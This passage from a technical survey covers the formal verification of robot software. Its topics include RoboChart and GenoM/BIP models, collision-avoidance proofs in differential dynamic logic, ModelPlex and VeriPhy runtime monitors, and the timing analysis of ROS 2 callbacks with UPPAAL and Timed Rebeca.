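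|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | Running out of battery, getting stuck | PRISM | 3 |
| Painting robot | Response to power loss and voltage changes | FDR | 4 |
| Underwater vehicle | Deadlock in its safety monitor | Isabelle | 1 |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | Response to a request, reachability, deadlock, endless internal activity | FDR | 4 |

They report no failures among the 12 requirements. Most of the models came from earlier, validated studies, so the results give little idea of how well the method works on a faulty design. If a check fails, the software records the failure, but the engineer has to find and study the counterexample separately.

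They give checking times for only one requirement, about the mail robot's battery. It needed eight checks, one for each office, and each took about 40 to 44 seconds on a model with 643,972 states. Generating the assertions and updating the assurance case took less than 0.7 seconds for the slowest of the four robots.

Human work takes much longer. Yan and colleagues estimate that putting a requirement into a template takes 5 to 10 minutes. This replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing an assertion and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the assurance case, so the template may not save time at first. It saves time when the robot's model changes, because the software can then repeat the checks and updates automatically, though someone still has to add Isabelle results to the assurance case by hand. The templates also help engineers who cannot write CSP.

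A closer look at the mail robot shows how little a successful check can establish. The system requirement is that the robot delivers the mail, and the three requirements meant to support it are weak:

- The probability of running out of power must be below 0.5 at each of the eight offices. If it were 0.12 at every office, the robot would pass, yet it would run out of power in 96% of its runs.
- The robot must make more than eight moves on average before its battery is empty. The battery starts with 20 units and each move uses one, so it cannot be empty before the twentieth move, whatever route the robot takes.
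- There must be at least one possible run in which the robot never gets stuck. One lucky run is enough.

The painting robot has a more dangerous version of the problem with the flag. When its power supply fails, the controller must set the desired voltage to zero, because a spark could ignite the paint. Yan and colleagues used the template without a deadline, so a controller that froze at that moment and left the voltage unchanged would pass.

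The printed assertion is also too strict because, after the power fails, it permits no other event before the voltage setting becomes zero. Another requirement uses the same template for the control signal to the transformer, which must also become zero. If both requirements start from the same power-failure event, a controller can satisfy them only by sending neither zero. The actual check may have hidden unrelated events, as the deadline template does, but the printed assertion does not.

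### Generating the model and the program together

A RoboChart model can still differ from the software that runs on the robot. Researchers at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse narrow this gap by generating both from one specification. With their tool, GenoM, the programmer divides each component into services and tasks and writes the calculations as short C or C++ functions called codels. GenoM then generates the surrounding program that runs the codels and exchanges data with other components.

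In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) automatically translated GenoM components into BIP. A BIP model has three layers: the behaviour of each component, the interactions between components, and the priorities among interactions. The team added safety rules for their rover, Dala, such as not moving while it takes a high-resolution picture. The BIP engine then ran the model on the rover, calling the components' codels and blocking any interaction that would break a rule.

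One safety rule, which stopped the navigation component from reading an obstacle map that was too old, caused a deadlock with the mapping component. When the map reached the age limit, navigation had to wait. But all the components shared a clock that could advance only when all of them were ready, so the mapping component stopped too and could not produce a newer map. D-Finder, a tool that looks for deadlocks in BIP models, found the problem. The researchers first tried cancelling the rover's movement when the map was too old, but D-Finder found a similar deadlock when the movement was already being cancelled. Their second repair cancelled the movement only if it was still in progress.

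D-Finder took between 14 seconds and almost 14 minutes to check a single component. It took about five minutes to check five components together, a model with roughly 10<sup>90</sup> states. Running the rover through BIP used about ten times as much processor time as GenoM alone, though a mission of four and a half minutes took only four seconds longer. This comparison excluded the safety rules, so the overhead of enforcing them is unknown.

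In *GenoM3 Templates*, Foughali, Ingrand and Mallet (2018) added the longest time each codel can take, which let them check deadlines on a quadcopter with five components and 13 tasks. Using a model checker, they showed in about seven minutes that every task finishes on time on a four-core computer while the quadcopter hovers. Three cores are also enough, but with two, the position-estimation task can miss its deadline. For a wheeled robot, they proved that at most 560 milliseconds pass between a stop request and the zero-speed command to the wheels. The planning task that handles the request runs only every 500 milliseconds, which probably explains most of the delay.

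These limits depend on codel times that the researchers measured in trial runs, and a codel could take longer in another run. The results are also specific to PocoLibs, the communication software used in the models. GenoM can generate ROS components from the same specification, but their timing would need a separate model. Neither study verifies the calculations inside the codels, so a mapping function could meet every deadline and still put an obstacle in the wrong place.

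### One language or separate tools

Instead of linked translations, Luckcuck and colleagues use contracts as an informal guide to separate checks. The best argument against this approach is their own Jackal study, where the agent's contract and the checks based on it ended up with different requirements. With a shared RoboChart model, a correction to the design reaches every translation. Ye and Woodcock first modelled the ultraviolet robot directly in PRISM, but switched to RoboChart because the PRISM model was difficult to get right and to keep consistent with the design.

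RoboChart could also have revealed the fault that can strand the Jackal after a failed movement. In a state machine, the agent's inaction would be a state with no way out, which a deadlock check can find. The check would probably report the agent's intended stop at the entrance too, so an engineer would have to tell the fault from the intended stop.

The case for contracts is strongest when the robot already exists. AJPF checked the Jackal's actual agent program, whereas a RoboChart model would be a new description that someone would have to compare with that program. Most of the Jackal's other software would become part of the robotic platform. Navigation, for example, might appear only as an operation called `move` and an event called `arrived`. The model would then treat the rover as having arrived even if it had stopped 20 centimetres short. A contract for Navigation can specify the permitted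 distance, and a simulation can test whether the rover stops within it.

Linked translations are most useful when engineers apply several to one robot, but this seems to be uncommon. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) observes that users of frameworks with several techniques are generally expected to apply only one. Yan and colleagues used three verification tools in their case studies, but only one for each robot. They therefore showed that RoboChart can serve different projects, but not that combining its translations reveals more about a single robot.

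None of these studies measures how much work it takes to remodel an existing ROS robot. The Jackal's agent has only five main plans, so drawing it as a state machine might be quick. Keeping the diagram up to date would take continuing work, because RoboTool generates C++ code but, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, does not deploy it in ROS automatically. With GenoM, programmers would not have to maintain a separate model, but they would first have to reorganise their existing nodes into services and codels.

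RoboChart is probably worth the effort for a new controller with complicated event order or timing, but contracts are more practical for established ROS packages and neural networks. Engineers can also combine the two by writing a contract for every platform event that the RoboChart model relies on. The contract for `arrived` would state how close the rover must be to its destination, and the tests of Navigation would have to show that the rover gets that close.

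## Proving motion safety and monitoring the real controller

In a RoboChart model, `move` can be a single operation of the platform, but a real rover keeps rolling after it decides to stop. Proving that it stops before reaching a storage drum therefore requires a hybrid model. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for writing such models and stating their properties. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks dL proofs and automates many of their steps.

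### Decisions and motion in one program

A dL model is called a hybrid program. It resembles ordinary code, but it can contain differential equations and can leave choices open.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | Set *x* to the value of *e* |
| *x* := ∗ | Set *x* to any real number |
| ?*F* | Continue only if *F* is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
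| *x*′ = *e* & *F* | Let *x* change at rate *e* for any length of time, as long as *F* stays true |

The formula [α]*F* means that *F* is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩*F* means that it is true after at least one. Safety proofs use [α]*F*. Continuous motion may end after any length of time, so [α]*F* also means that *F* is true throughout the motion.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used dL to prove that a broad class of wheeled robots avoids collisions. Their basic model has the form (*control*; *motion*)*. In the control part, the robot has three options:

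- It can always brake as hard as possible.
- If it is at rest, it can stay there.
- If a safety condition holds, it can accelerate and choose a new curve.

The robot then moves for at most ε seconds, the longest control cycle, before it decides again. This time includes delays in the sensors, computer and motors, and an engineer has to determine it by analysing the robot's timing. Without this limit, the controller might never run again and no robot would be safe.

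The model follows the dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle-avoidance method that considers only speeds and curves from which the robot could still stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues leave out the algorithm's next step, which picks the option that makes the most progress. They prove that every permitted option is safe, so the result holds whichever one the real program picks. Similarly, the model allows any obstacle to be chosen, so the proof must cover the nearest one.

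### The distance to a stationary obstacle

Mitsch and colleagues define safety in several ways, depending on what the robot can be blamed for:

- **Static safety:** The robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** The robot never collides with anything while it is moving. A moving obstacle may still run into it after it has stopped.
- **Passive friendly safety:** The robot also leaves a moving obstacle enough room to stop.

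When a robot drives straight towards an obstacle at speed *v*, the worst case for static safety is that it has just decided to accelerate at its maximum rate *A* and cannot decide again for ε seconds.

1. During the cycle, it travels ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *A*ε.
2. It then brakes at rate *b* and travels another (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*) before it stops.

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for choosing to accelerate:

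distance > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

The paper derives this condition by adding the extra distance that the acceleration causes to the distance needed to brake from *v*.

Suppose the speed is 1 m/s, the acceleration and braking rates are both 1 m/s², and ε is 0.1 s. The robot travels 0.105 m during the cycle and reaches 1.1 m/s. It needs another 0.605 m to stop, so the obstacle must be more than 0.71 m away.

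The proof relies on a weaker condition, that the distance is always greater than *v*²/(2*b*), which is 0.5 m here. A robot 0.6 m from the obstacle is therefore still safe, but it may only brake. KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, checked that this condition is an invariant of the model's loop. For the motion part, the researchers supplied further invariants, such as a square around the robot's last position that the robot cannot have left yet. These let the prover reason about curved paths without solving the equations of motion.

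To simplify the arithmetic, the model requires a safe distance along at least one of the two coordinate axes. An obstacle in a diagonal direction may then have to be 1.00 m away before the robot can accelerate, which is stricter than necessary but safe.

The printed theorem needs a small correction. Its starting condition requires the robot to be at rest, but it should also require a positive distance between the robot and any obstacle. Without that requirement, the condition includes a robot that is already touching a drum.

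The robot and the obstacle are both points in the model. To apply the result to a real rover, an engineer enlarges each obstacle to account for the rover's shape. If the system claim requires a clearance around the drums, the engineer can include it in the enlargement.

### Moving obstacles and imperfect hardware

If obstacles can move at speeds up to *V*, the robot has to allow for how far one could travel towards it before the robot stops. In the example, stopping takes up to 1.2 s, including the control cycle. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, so the required distance rises to 1.91 m.

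Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions of the result for inaccurate sensors and weak brakes. The table applies their formulas to the same robot, with illustrative values for the errors. Each of the last four rows adds one complication to the 1.91 m case.

| Situation | Distance must exceed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0.71 m |
| Obstacle moves at up to 1 m/s | 1.91 m |
| Position estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 m | 2.01 m |
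| Speed measurement is wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 2.14 m |
| Brakes may work at only half strength | 3.62 m |
| Obstacle needs room to stop: 0.5 s to react, then braking at 1 m/s² | 2.91 m |

Weak brakes matter most here because they lengthen the robot's stopping distance and give the obstacle more time to approach. The model allows for a rover that accelerates on good ground and then brakes on a slippery patch, but it assumes that a known minimum braking force is always available.

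These formulas are more reliable than the paper's table of minimum distances for moving obstacles, which repeats the values for stationary ones. With ε at 0.05 s and every other parameter at 1, the table gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives about 1.70 m. An engineer who used the table would let the robot accelerate when it was more than a metre too close to the obstacle.

The formula can also set a speed limit. With the same values and 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, as in a corridor, the robot can drive at up to 1.48 m/s if obstacles are stationary but only 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of space, the limits are 0.61 m/s for stationary obstacles and 0.12 m/s for moving ones.

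All these results assume fixed limits on the errors. An engineer who sets a limit that measurements sometimes exceed, such as two standard deviations, gets a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. The proof for inaccurate speed measurements also assumes that the robot can still tell when it has stopped.

### Proving that the robot arrives

A robot that never moves satisfies all three definitions of safety. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a robot can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty path and stop within a chosen distance of it. For example, with *b* = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot must approach at less than 0.8 m/s to stop within 20 cm of the waypoint on either side.

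The first version of this theorem shows only that some sequence of decisions gets the robot to the region. A second version, with a stricter controller, shows that every run arrives before a deadline. For example, if a rover starts at rest 5 m from the edge of the region, accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and approaches at 0.5 m/s, the deadline must be more than 11.1 s. The Jackal's contracts have no such guarantee.

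Guaranteeing that a robot reaches its goal is harder when obstacles can move, because one could block every route. In a proof about crossing an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed, so it cannot stop in the way.

They report that 85% of the proof steps were automatic. Most of the manual steps were simple arithmetic, but people also had to supply the crucial invariants, so the percentage understates the human contribution.

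Relying on a proof also requires trusting the prover. KeYmaera X has a small core that assumes the basic rules of dL are correct. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) verifies these rules in PVS, a separate general-purpose theorem prover. Engineers can now carry out dL proofs in PVS, but those proofs don't show that the model fits the robot.

### ModelPlex and VeriPhy

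ModelPlex turns a proved dL model into a runtime monitor, which checks whether the model allows the change in the robot's state from one sample to the next. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, ModelPlex starts from a formula of the form ⟨α⟩(*x*⁺ = *x*), where α is one pass through the model's loop and *x*⁺ is the new value of a variable *x*. The formula is true if at least one run of α leads from the old values to the new ones.

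A robot could not evaluate this formula quickly, because α contains open choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore uses a proof to transform it into ordinary arithmetic in advance. For the obstacle-avoidance model, the resulting monitor accepts a command if the assumptions about obstacles and timing hold and the command fits one of the three options: full braking, staying at rest, or accelerating at a safe distance.

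Suppose the robot from the earlier example is 0.6 m from a stationary obstacle, and its controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The monitor rejects the command because it isn't full braking, the robot isn't at rest, and the distance is less than 0.71 m. The robot then brakes fully as a fallback. The proof shows that braking is still safe because the robot needs only 0.5 m to stop.

The controller can therefore be any program, including a neural network, because the safety proof depends only on the monitor and the fallback. An older method called Simplex also switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex by generating its monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct, and by checking the physical behaviour as well as the commands.

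A controller monitor can reject a bad command before the robot carries it out, but a motion monitor detects a problem only after it has begun, such as the wheels slipping more than the model allows. The robot can still brake at that point, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

Engineers should generate the monitor from the model rather than copy it from Mitsch and colleagues, because their printed formula uses the variable for the robot's direction where their text describes a check on the obstacle's speed.

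The monitor must also remain correct when it is translated into a program. The proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round them, and rounding could make a distance just below the limit appear to be just above it. VeriPhy, a chain of tools for dL, compiles the monitor and the fallback into machine code, using arithmetic that accounts for rounding. It also produces formal proofs that the resulting program takes only actions the original model allows. By contrast, Müller et al. (2019) translate verified components into C and assume that the C compiler is correct.

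VeriPhy's guarantee still depends on assumptions about the world. It fails if a sensor reports the wrong position, if the motion falls outside the model, or if the planner supplies an unsafe route.

### Following waypoints in simulation

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated car in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019). VeriPhy's only earlier test used a slow robot that moved in a straight line, while the new model includes acceleration and curves. A planner supplies each waypoint, the curve that leads to it, and a minimum and maximum arrival speed. The car must stay within a set tolerance of the curve and reach the waypoint at a speed within those limits.

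This definition of safety doesn't include obstacles, so it ensures a collision-free drive only if the planner's curves, widened by the tolerance, are free of obstacles. In return, it let the researchers prove that the car can still reach its waypoint whenever it is moving forward and has not already passed it.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and 53,883 automatic steps in KeYmaera X. The proof about reaching the waypoint took 589 manual interactions and 225,607 automatic steps. The finished proofs run in 23 and 73 seconds, respectively. Tolerance, acceleration and cycle time are symbols in both proofs, so the proofs don't have to be repeated for another vehicle that fits the same model.

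The researchers drove the car around three courses in the simulator AirSim, with a tolerance of 1 m. They used a simple controller that switches between full left and full right steering, and three versions of a smoother one that steers in proportion to the error. They compared these controllers with amateur human drivers. The simulator's sensors were perfect, but its physics was more complicated than the model's.

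The monitor rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of the commands. The car's motion violated the model far more often:

| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Fast, wide curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right switching | 36.8% | 18.6% | Did not finish |
| Smooth, slowest version | 8.23% | 3.95% | 66% |
| Smooth, fastest version | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Human | 41.3% | 21.1% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. This is true of the smooth controllers on the first two courses. On the third, where the car averaged 29.5 m/s, its motion under these controllers failed two-thirds of the checks, so the evidence for safety there comes mainly from simulation. Because the car braked after an alarm, we also can't tell from these runs whether it would otherwise have broken a speed limit, or how many alarms were false.

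### The same model on a ROS 2 driving system

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies a slightly modified version of the waypoint model to Autoware, an open-source driving system built on ROS 2. Ishii had to redo the original proofs because they relied on features that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer have.

Autoware's controller often switches to a new waypoint before it reaches the current one, whereas the model follows a single waypoint to the end. Ishii treated the later waypoints as disturbances to the steering and acceleration, and used a monitor to check whether they stayed within the model's limits. Ishii wrote this monitor by hand instead of generating it with ModelPlex, and applied it to recordings after the runs, so it could not make the car brake.

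The experiment used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each ran in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has more detailed physics. Ishii divided the recordings into overlapping segments, each following the car towards one waypoint. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

| Result for a segment | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
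| Did not meet the model's starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Stayed within the model and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Stayed within the model but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Violated the model but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violated the model and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The false alarms, shown in the fourth row, make up about 16% of the alarms in the simple simulator and 10% in AWSIM. These figures depend strongly on the tolerances. With a speed tolerance of 3.2 m/s, more segments count as reaching the target, and most alarms in both simulators are false. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, only 63.9% of segments in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM stay within the model and reach the target.

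No segment that stayed within the model missed its target at any tolerance tested, which is why Ishii describes the monitor as sound. But the theorem proves only that some choice of accelerations would bring the car to the waypoint. The evidence that Autoware makes such a choice comes from the roughly 2,000 to 2,800 segments analysed in each simulator.

That evidence also has gaps. Ishii excluded segments whose recordings did not reach the target. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM failed without producing a recording. The monitor assumed a control cycle of at most 0.03 s, the longest observed, but Autoware's settings allow 0.06 s.

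### Contracts for components that move

The models described so far put the robot and its surroundings into one program. A larger robot would need a separate proof for each component, but combining these proofs is difficult because time passes for all components at once. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) warn that results about hybrid components do not always carry over to the combined system. Two components may also affect each other physically without exchanging a message, for instance when a robot pushes an object.

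In *Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues add information about time to the contracts. Their example has a remote control that sends recommended speeds, a robot that follows them only when it is safe, and a moving obstacle. A change contract limits the difference between two consecutive values, such as two recommended speeds. A delay contract limits how far a value can drift as time passes. For example, if an obstacle moves at no more than 1 m/s and the robot last measured the obstacle's position 0.3 s ago, the obstacle may have moved up to 0.3 m closer.

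Luckcuck and colleagues' contracts have no equivalent of a delay contract, which lets the receiving component calculate how wrong an old position could be. Such a contract would not help with the Jackal's outdated radiation reading, because the reading's colour can change abruptly when the rover enters a contaminated area.

*Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, by Müller et al., gives precise conditions under which connected components are compatible. If each component satisfies its contract and the connections meet these conditions, the combined system inherits the components' safety. This argument is entirely formal, unlike the step from contracts to checks in the Jackal study.

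However, a contract proved for a dL component still applies only to a model of its software. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) developed a way to include the real code in the proof. In their example, a Java program controls a car that approaches a stop sign. KeY, a verifier for Java, can handle the program's integer overflow and stored data, and KeYmaera X can handle the car's motion, but neither can handle both. Their logic combines the code and the motion in one looping program and reuses proofs from each tool. They proved in Isabelle that its combination rules are sound.

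Teuber and colleagues argue that this is better than joining separate contracts, which requires an extra argument outside the logic of either tool. With such a proof for the rover, engineers might not need to compare a controller's code with a hand-written model of it. But most ROS nodes are in C++ or Python, so they would first need a program logic for those languages. They would still need a motion monitor, because a proof about the code cannot show that the wheels grip the floor as well as the equations assume.

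## Verifying timing and message delivery

To prove that a rover stops in time, an engineer must know how long its software can take to react. On a ROS 2 robot, that time depends on how messages travel between nodes and when each node's code runs. The contracts described so far specify neither, because they require only that an output "eventually" follows an input.

### From publisher to callback

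A ROS 2 node does its work in callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. Suppose one node publishes a laser scan, and a callback in another node should stop the rover if the scan shows an obstacle. The publisher passes the scan to a communication layer, usually an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard, which puts it in the subscriber's queue. The scan waits there until the executor, which schedules the node's callbacks, runs the callback that processes it.

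*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how message delivery settings affect the delay. In synchronous mode, the publishing callback can't continue until it has sent the message. In asynchronous mode, a separate thread sends the message, so the callback finishes sooner but the message may reach the queue later. Developers can also choose "reliable" delivery, which makes DDS resend messages that the network loses, but a full queue can still discard messages after they arrive.

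### How the executor chooses a callback

The default executor uses a single thread and works in rounds:

1. It checks which callbacks have a message or timer event to process. This moment is a polling point.
2. It puts each of these callbacks in a list, the wait set. A callback appears there only once, even if ten messages are waiting for it.
3. It runs the timers first, then subscriptions, service requests, service responses and finally any other events. Among callbacks of the same type, the one that the program created first goes first.
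4. Each callback runs to the end. No other callback on this executor can interrupt it, although the operating system can pause the whole thread.
5. When the wait set is empty, the executor polls again.

A message that arrives just after a polling point therefore waits for the whole round, even if its callback has the highest priority.

Casini and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the ROS 2 releases from Foxy to Iron. In Dashing and earlier releases, the executor checked the timers after every callback, so a timer never had to wait for a whole round. In *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*, Dust, Gu and colleagues found the newer behaviour already in Eloquent, the release between Dashing and Foxy. In Jazzy, developers have begun to replace the priority order within a round with first-come, first-served order. Upgrading ROS 2 can therefore change a robot's reaction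 time even if the robot's own code stays the same.

ROS 2 now also includes an events executor, which keeps events in a queue and selects the next one after every callback. *Reconciling ROS 2 with Classical Real-Time Scheduling of Periodic Tasks* (2025) adds priorities to this executor with minor modifications and reports fewer dropped jobs than with the default executor. A long callback still can't be interrupted once it starts.

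A multi-threaded executor can run several callbacks at once, but extra threads may not help because, by default, all of a node's callbacks belong to one "mutually exclusive" group, in which only one can run at a time. High-priority callbacks can also repeatedly overtake a low-priority one in the same group, so it never runs. Casini and colleagues note that two published timing analyses of this executor missed such cases.

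### A safety callback behind three long ones

A hypothetical rover runs four subscription callbacks on one default executor. The stop callback takes 5 ms, the map update 80 ms, the image classifier 150 ms and the route planner 200 ms. A stop message arrives just after a polling point at which the other three callbacks were ready.

1. The executor runs those three callbacks, which takes 80 + 150 + 200 = 430 ms.
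2. It polls again and finds the stop message, along with new messages for the other three.
3. If the program created the stop callback last, the other three run again first, which takes another 430 ms.
4. The stop callback runs for 5 ms and finishes 865 ms after its message arrived.

*A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (Dust, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general bound for subscription callbacks on this executor, equal to twice the total execution time of all the callbacks. Here the bound is 870 ms. The extra 5 ms allows for an earlier stop message in the first round.

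At 1 m/s, the rover travels almost 87 cm before it begins to brake. With a control cycle of 0.865 s instead of 0.1 s, the previous section's formula for a stationary obstacle would require a distance of 2.98 m instead of 0.71 m.

The developer can shorten the delay without making any callback faster:

| Arrangement | Worst delay |
|---|---|
| Default executor, stop callback created last | 865 ms |
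| Default executor, stop callback created first | 435 ms |
| Events executor with priorities, stop callback highest | 205 ms |
| Separate executor for the stop callback, on its own processor core | 5 ms |

These figures exclude delivery time and small overheads, and they apply only if the executor has a processor core to itself. If other programs use half of the core's time, 865 ms of work takes about 1.7 s.

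Data can become stale on the same rover. Suppose its camera sends ten images a second. The classifier runs once per round, or about every 430 ms, so its queue fills up. If the queue holds ten images and each new one replaces the oldest, every image is between 0.9 and 1.0 s old when the classifier starts on it. With a queue of one, the image is at most 0.1 s old. The classifier skips most images in both cases.

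A queue of one would be a bad choice for commands, because a new command could replace an order to inspect a waypoint before the rover carried it out. Casini and colleagues report that a queue of two prevents losses if a subscription has a single synchronous publisher. The camera in this example would still overflow a queue of two. The result presumably applies when the publisher and subscriber share an executor, since each then runs at most once per round.

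### Checking callbacks with timed automata

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. Its transitions can depend on how much time has passed and can reset the clocks. The model checker UPPAAL explores the possible behaviour of several such automata running together.

So that engineers don't have to model each node from scratch, Dust and colleagues provide templates for periodic callbacks, for callbacks that run at listed times, and for the older and newer versions of the single-threaded executor. The engineer fills in each callback's type, priority, execution time, queue length, and period or arrival times. The model ignores the contents of messages and represents a queue as a counter. Two queries then cover the main questions:

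- `A[] cb.NoOverflow` asks whether the queue of callback `cb` never overflows.
- A query beginning with `sup` finds the longest time from a callback's release, when its message or timer event arrives, until it finishes.

Dust and colleagues compared the models with real ROS 2 nodes in two scenarios, using callbacks that each ran for 500 ms. In one scenario, a timer finished 0.8 s after its release in Dashing, but 2.8 s after its release in Eloquent and Humble. In the other, a timer was due every 1.3 s. Eloquent and Humble ran it only four times out of six because a timer's queue holds one release and cannot be enlarged, an overflow that UPPAAL also detected.

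The longest delays in the models matched the measured ones in 33 of 34 comparisons. In the remaining case, UPPAAL gave 1.0 s and the measurement was 0.9 s. Two events could happen in either order, and UPPAAL's exhaustive search covered both, while the single real run had shown only the faster one. However, the `sup` query ignores skipped releases, so an engineer who ran only this query would miss the two lost timer events.

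The close match is limited evidence because the researchers fixed the execution times and knew when every message would arrive. Execution times can vary in practice. For example, a route planner takes longer on some maps than on others. The models also stop at a chosen time to limit the number of states, so a proof that a queue doesn't overflow in the first ten seconds doesn't rule out an overflow after an hour of slow filling.

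Dust and colleagues later generated these models automatically from recordings of a running system. This avoids copying errors, but the longest execution time in a recording may not be the longest possible one. The recordings also lacked message arrival times, so the researchers used publishing times, which leave out the delivery delay.

They added templates for the delay along a whole chain of callbacks on one executor, and applied them to a benchmark that imitates part of the Autoware driving system. For a conceptual design, their results agreed with earlier calculations by other researchers. But the templates use a bound from those same researchers, twice the total execution time, so the agreement shows that the model combines the delays correctly, not that the bound holds on a robot.

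*Modeling and Verification of ROS 2 Callback Concurrency Using UPPAAL Model Checker* (Shin, 2026) covers callback groups and multiple threads in the ROS 2 releases Humble, Iron and Jazzy. The checks revealed callbacks that never get to run and threads that receive an unfair share of the work. To avoid a state explosion, Shin limits how many times each callback can become ready, so a successful check holds only up to that number of activations.

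### Calculating a bound on the response time

Response-time analysis calculates an upper limit on a delay without exploring individual states. Casini and others published the first such analysis for ROS 2 in 2019. It needs three kinds of input:

- the longest execution time of each callback;
- the largest number of events that can trigger a callback within any period of a given length;
- the least processor time that the operating system gives each executor within any such period.

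The engineer supplies the event limits for the first callbacks in a chain, such as sensor timers, and the analysis derives the limits for later ones. For each callback, it searches for the worst moment for a message to arrive while the executor is continuously busy. In its basic form, the analysis then adds the callbacks' worst response times to get an upper limit on the chain's response time.

Adding the worst-case delays of individual callbacks can overestimate the delay of a chain. Suppose the invented rover's map update triggers the route planner, and neither has a backlog of messages. All four callbacks together take 435 ms, so the general bound is 870 ms for each callback and 1.74 s for the two in sequence. But the chain takes at most three rounds, or 1.305 s. The map message waits for one round, the map update runs in the second and the planner runs in the third. The two callbacks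 can't both have their worst delay, because if the map update finishes at the end of a round, the planner's message reaches the next polling point almost immediately. The 2019 analysis includes a refinement that reduces this overestimate for callbacks on the same executor.

Later methods give tighter limits. One uses a limit on the total time of several consecutive runs of a callback instead of its single longest execution time, since a callback rarely takes that long on every run. Researchers also found that the priority of the last callback in a chain has the greatest effect on the chain's delay, so developers should raise that priority first.

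*End To end response time analysis of DDS based real time applications* adds message delivery to the response-time calculation, in both synchronous and asynchronous mode. This matters most when a chain crosses several executors or computers.

Lowering the calculated limit on delay doesn't necessarily reduce measured delays by the same proportion. Casini and colleagues describe an optimisation of autonomous racing software that reduced the calculated limit by up to 50.2% but the longest measured delay by only 19.8%. The calculated limit is still the better basis for a safety claim, because the longest delay in a test can be shorter than the longest possible one.

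The calculation is accurate only if its inputs are, and these are hard to obtain for reusable ROS packages whose execution times nobody has analysed. Most of the methods also ignore graphics processors, so a neural network that waits for a busy one can exceed a limit that the engineer calculated correctly for the main processor.

### Five robots in Timed Rebeca

Timing errors matter to claims about a system because of their physical effects. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) checks whether delays between laser scans, movements and waiting could make robots collide. Timed Rebeca describes a system as actors that send each other messages and process them one at a time. Messages can have delivery delays and expiry times. The model represents each ROS 2 node as an actor and each periodic timer as a message that an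 actor repeatedly sends to itself.

The researchers modelled five robots, each 0.4 m square, that cross paths on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. Each robot jumps between neighbouring cells, and a jump takes as long as the continuous movement would. Two rules limit the error this causes. The diagonal of a cell must be shorter than the robot, or the model could miss a collision between jumps. Crossing a cell must also take more than two scan periods, a rule that Trinh and colleagues base on an analogy with the sampling theorem for signals. With cells 0.255 m wide and a scan every 100 ms, the second rule keeps the speed below 1.275 m/s.

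They also wrote a ROS 2 program with the same algorithms and ran it five times in simulation for each of six cases:

| Time between scans | Robot speeds (m/s) | Model checking | States explored | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.8 | No collision | 19,264 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.7 | No collision | 20,554 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.4 to 0.9 | No collision | 15,747 | 0 of 5 |
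| 140 ms | All 0.9 | Collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| 100 ms | All 0.5 | Collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| 140 ms | 0.6 to 1.0 | Collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

In the fifth case, the most informative, every robot drove well below the speed limit, but they all had the same speed and waiting time, so they tended to reach the crossings together. Three of the five simulations passed, and a tester who had run only those three would have missed the problem. In the last case, one robot exceeded the limit of 0.91 m/s for the slower scans. By the researchers' rule, the model isn't reliable there, even though the simulations also failed.

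The evidence from the safe cases is weaker, because a team of robots that collided in 30% of its runs would still complete five runs without a collision about one time in six. The model and program also agree partly by design, because when a simulation showed a collision that the model had missed, Trinh and colleagues made the model more detailed until the two agreed. They wrote both by hand, used spot checks to compare them, and did not use physical robots.

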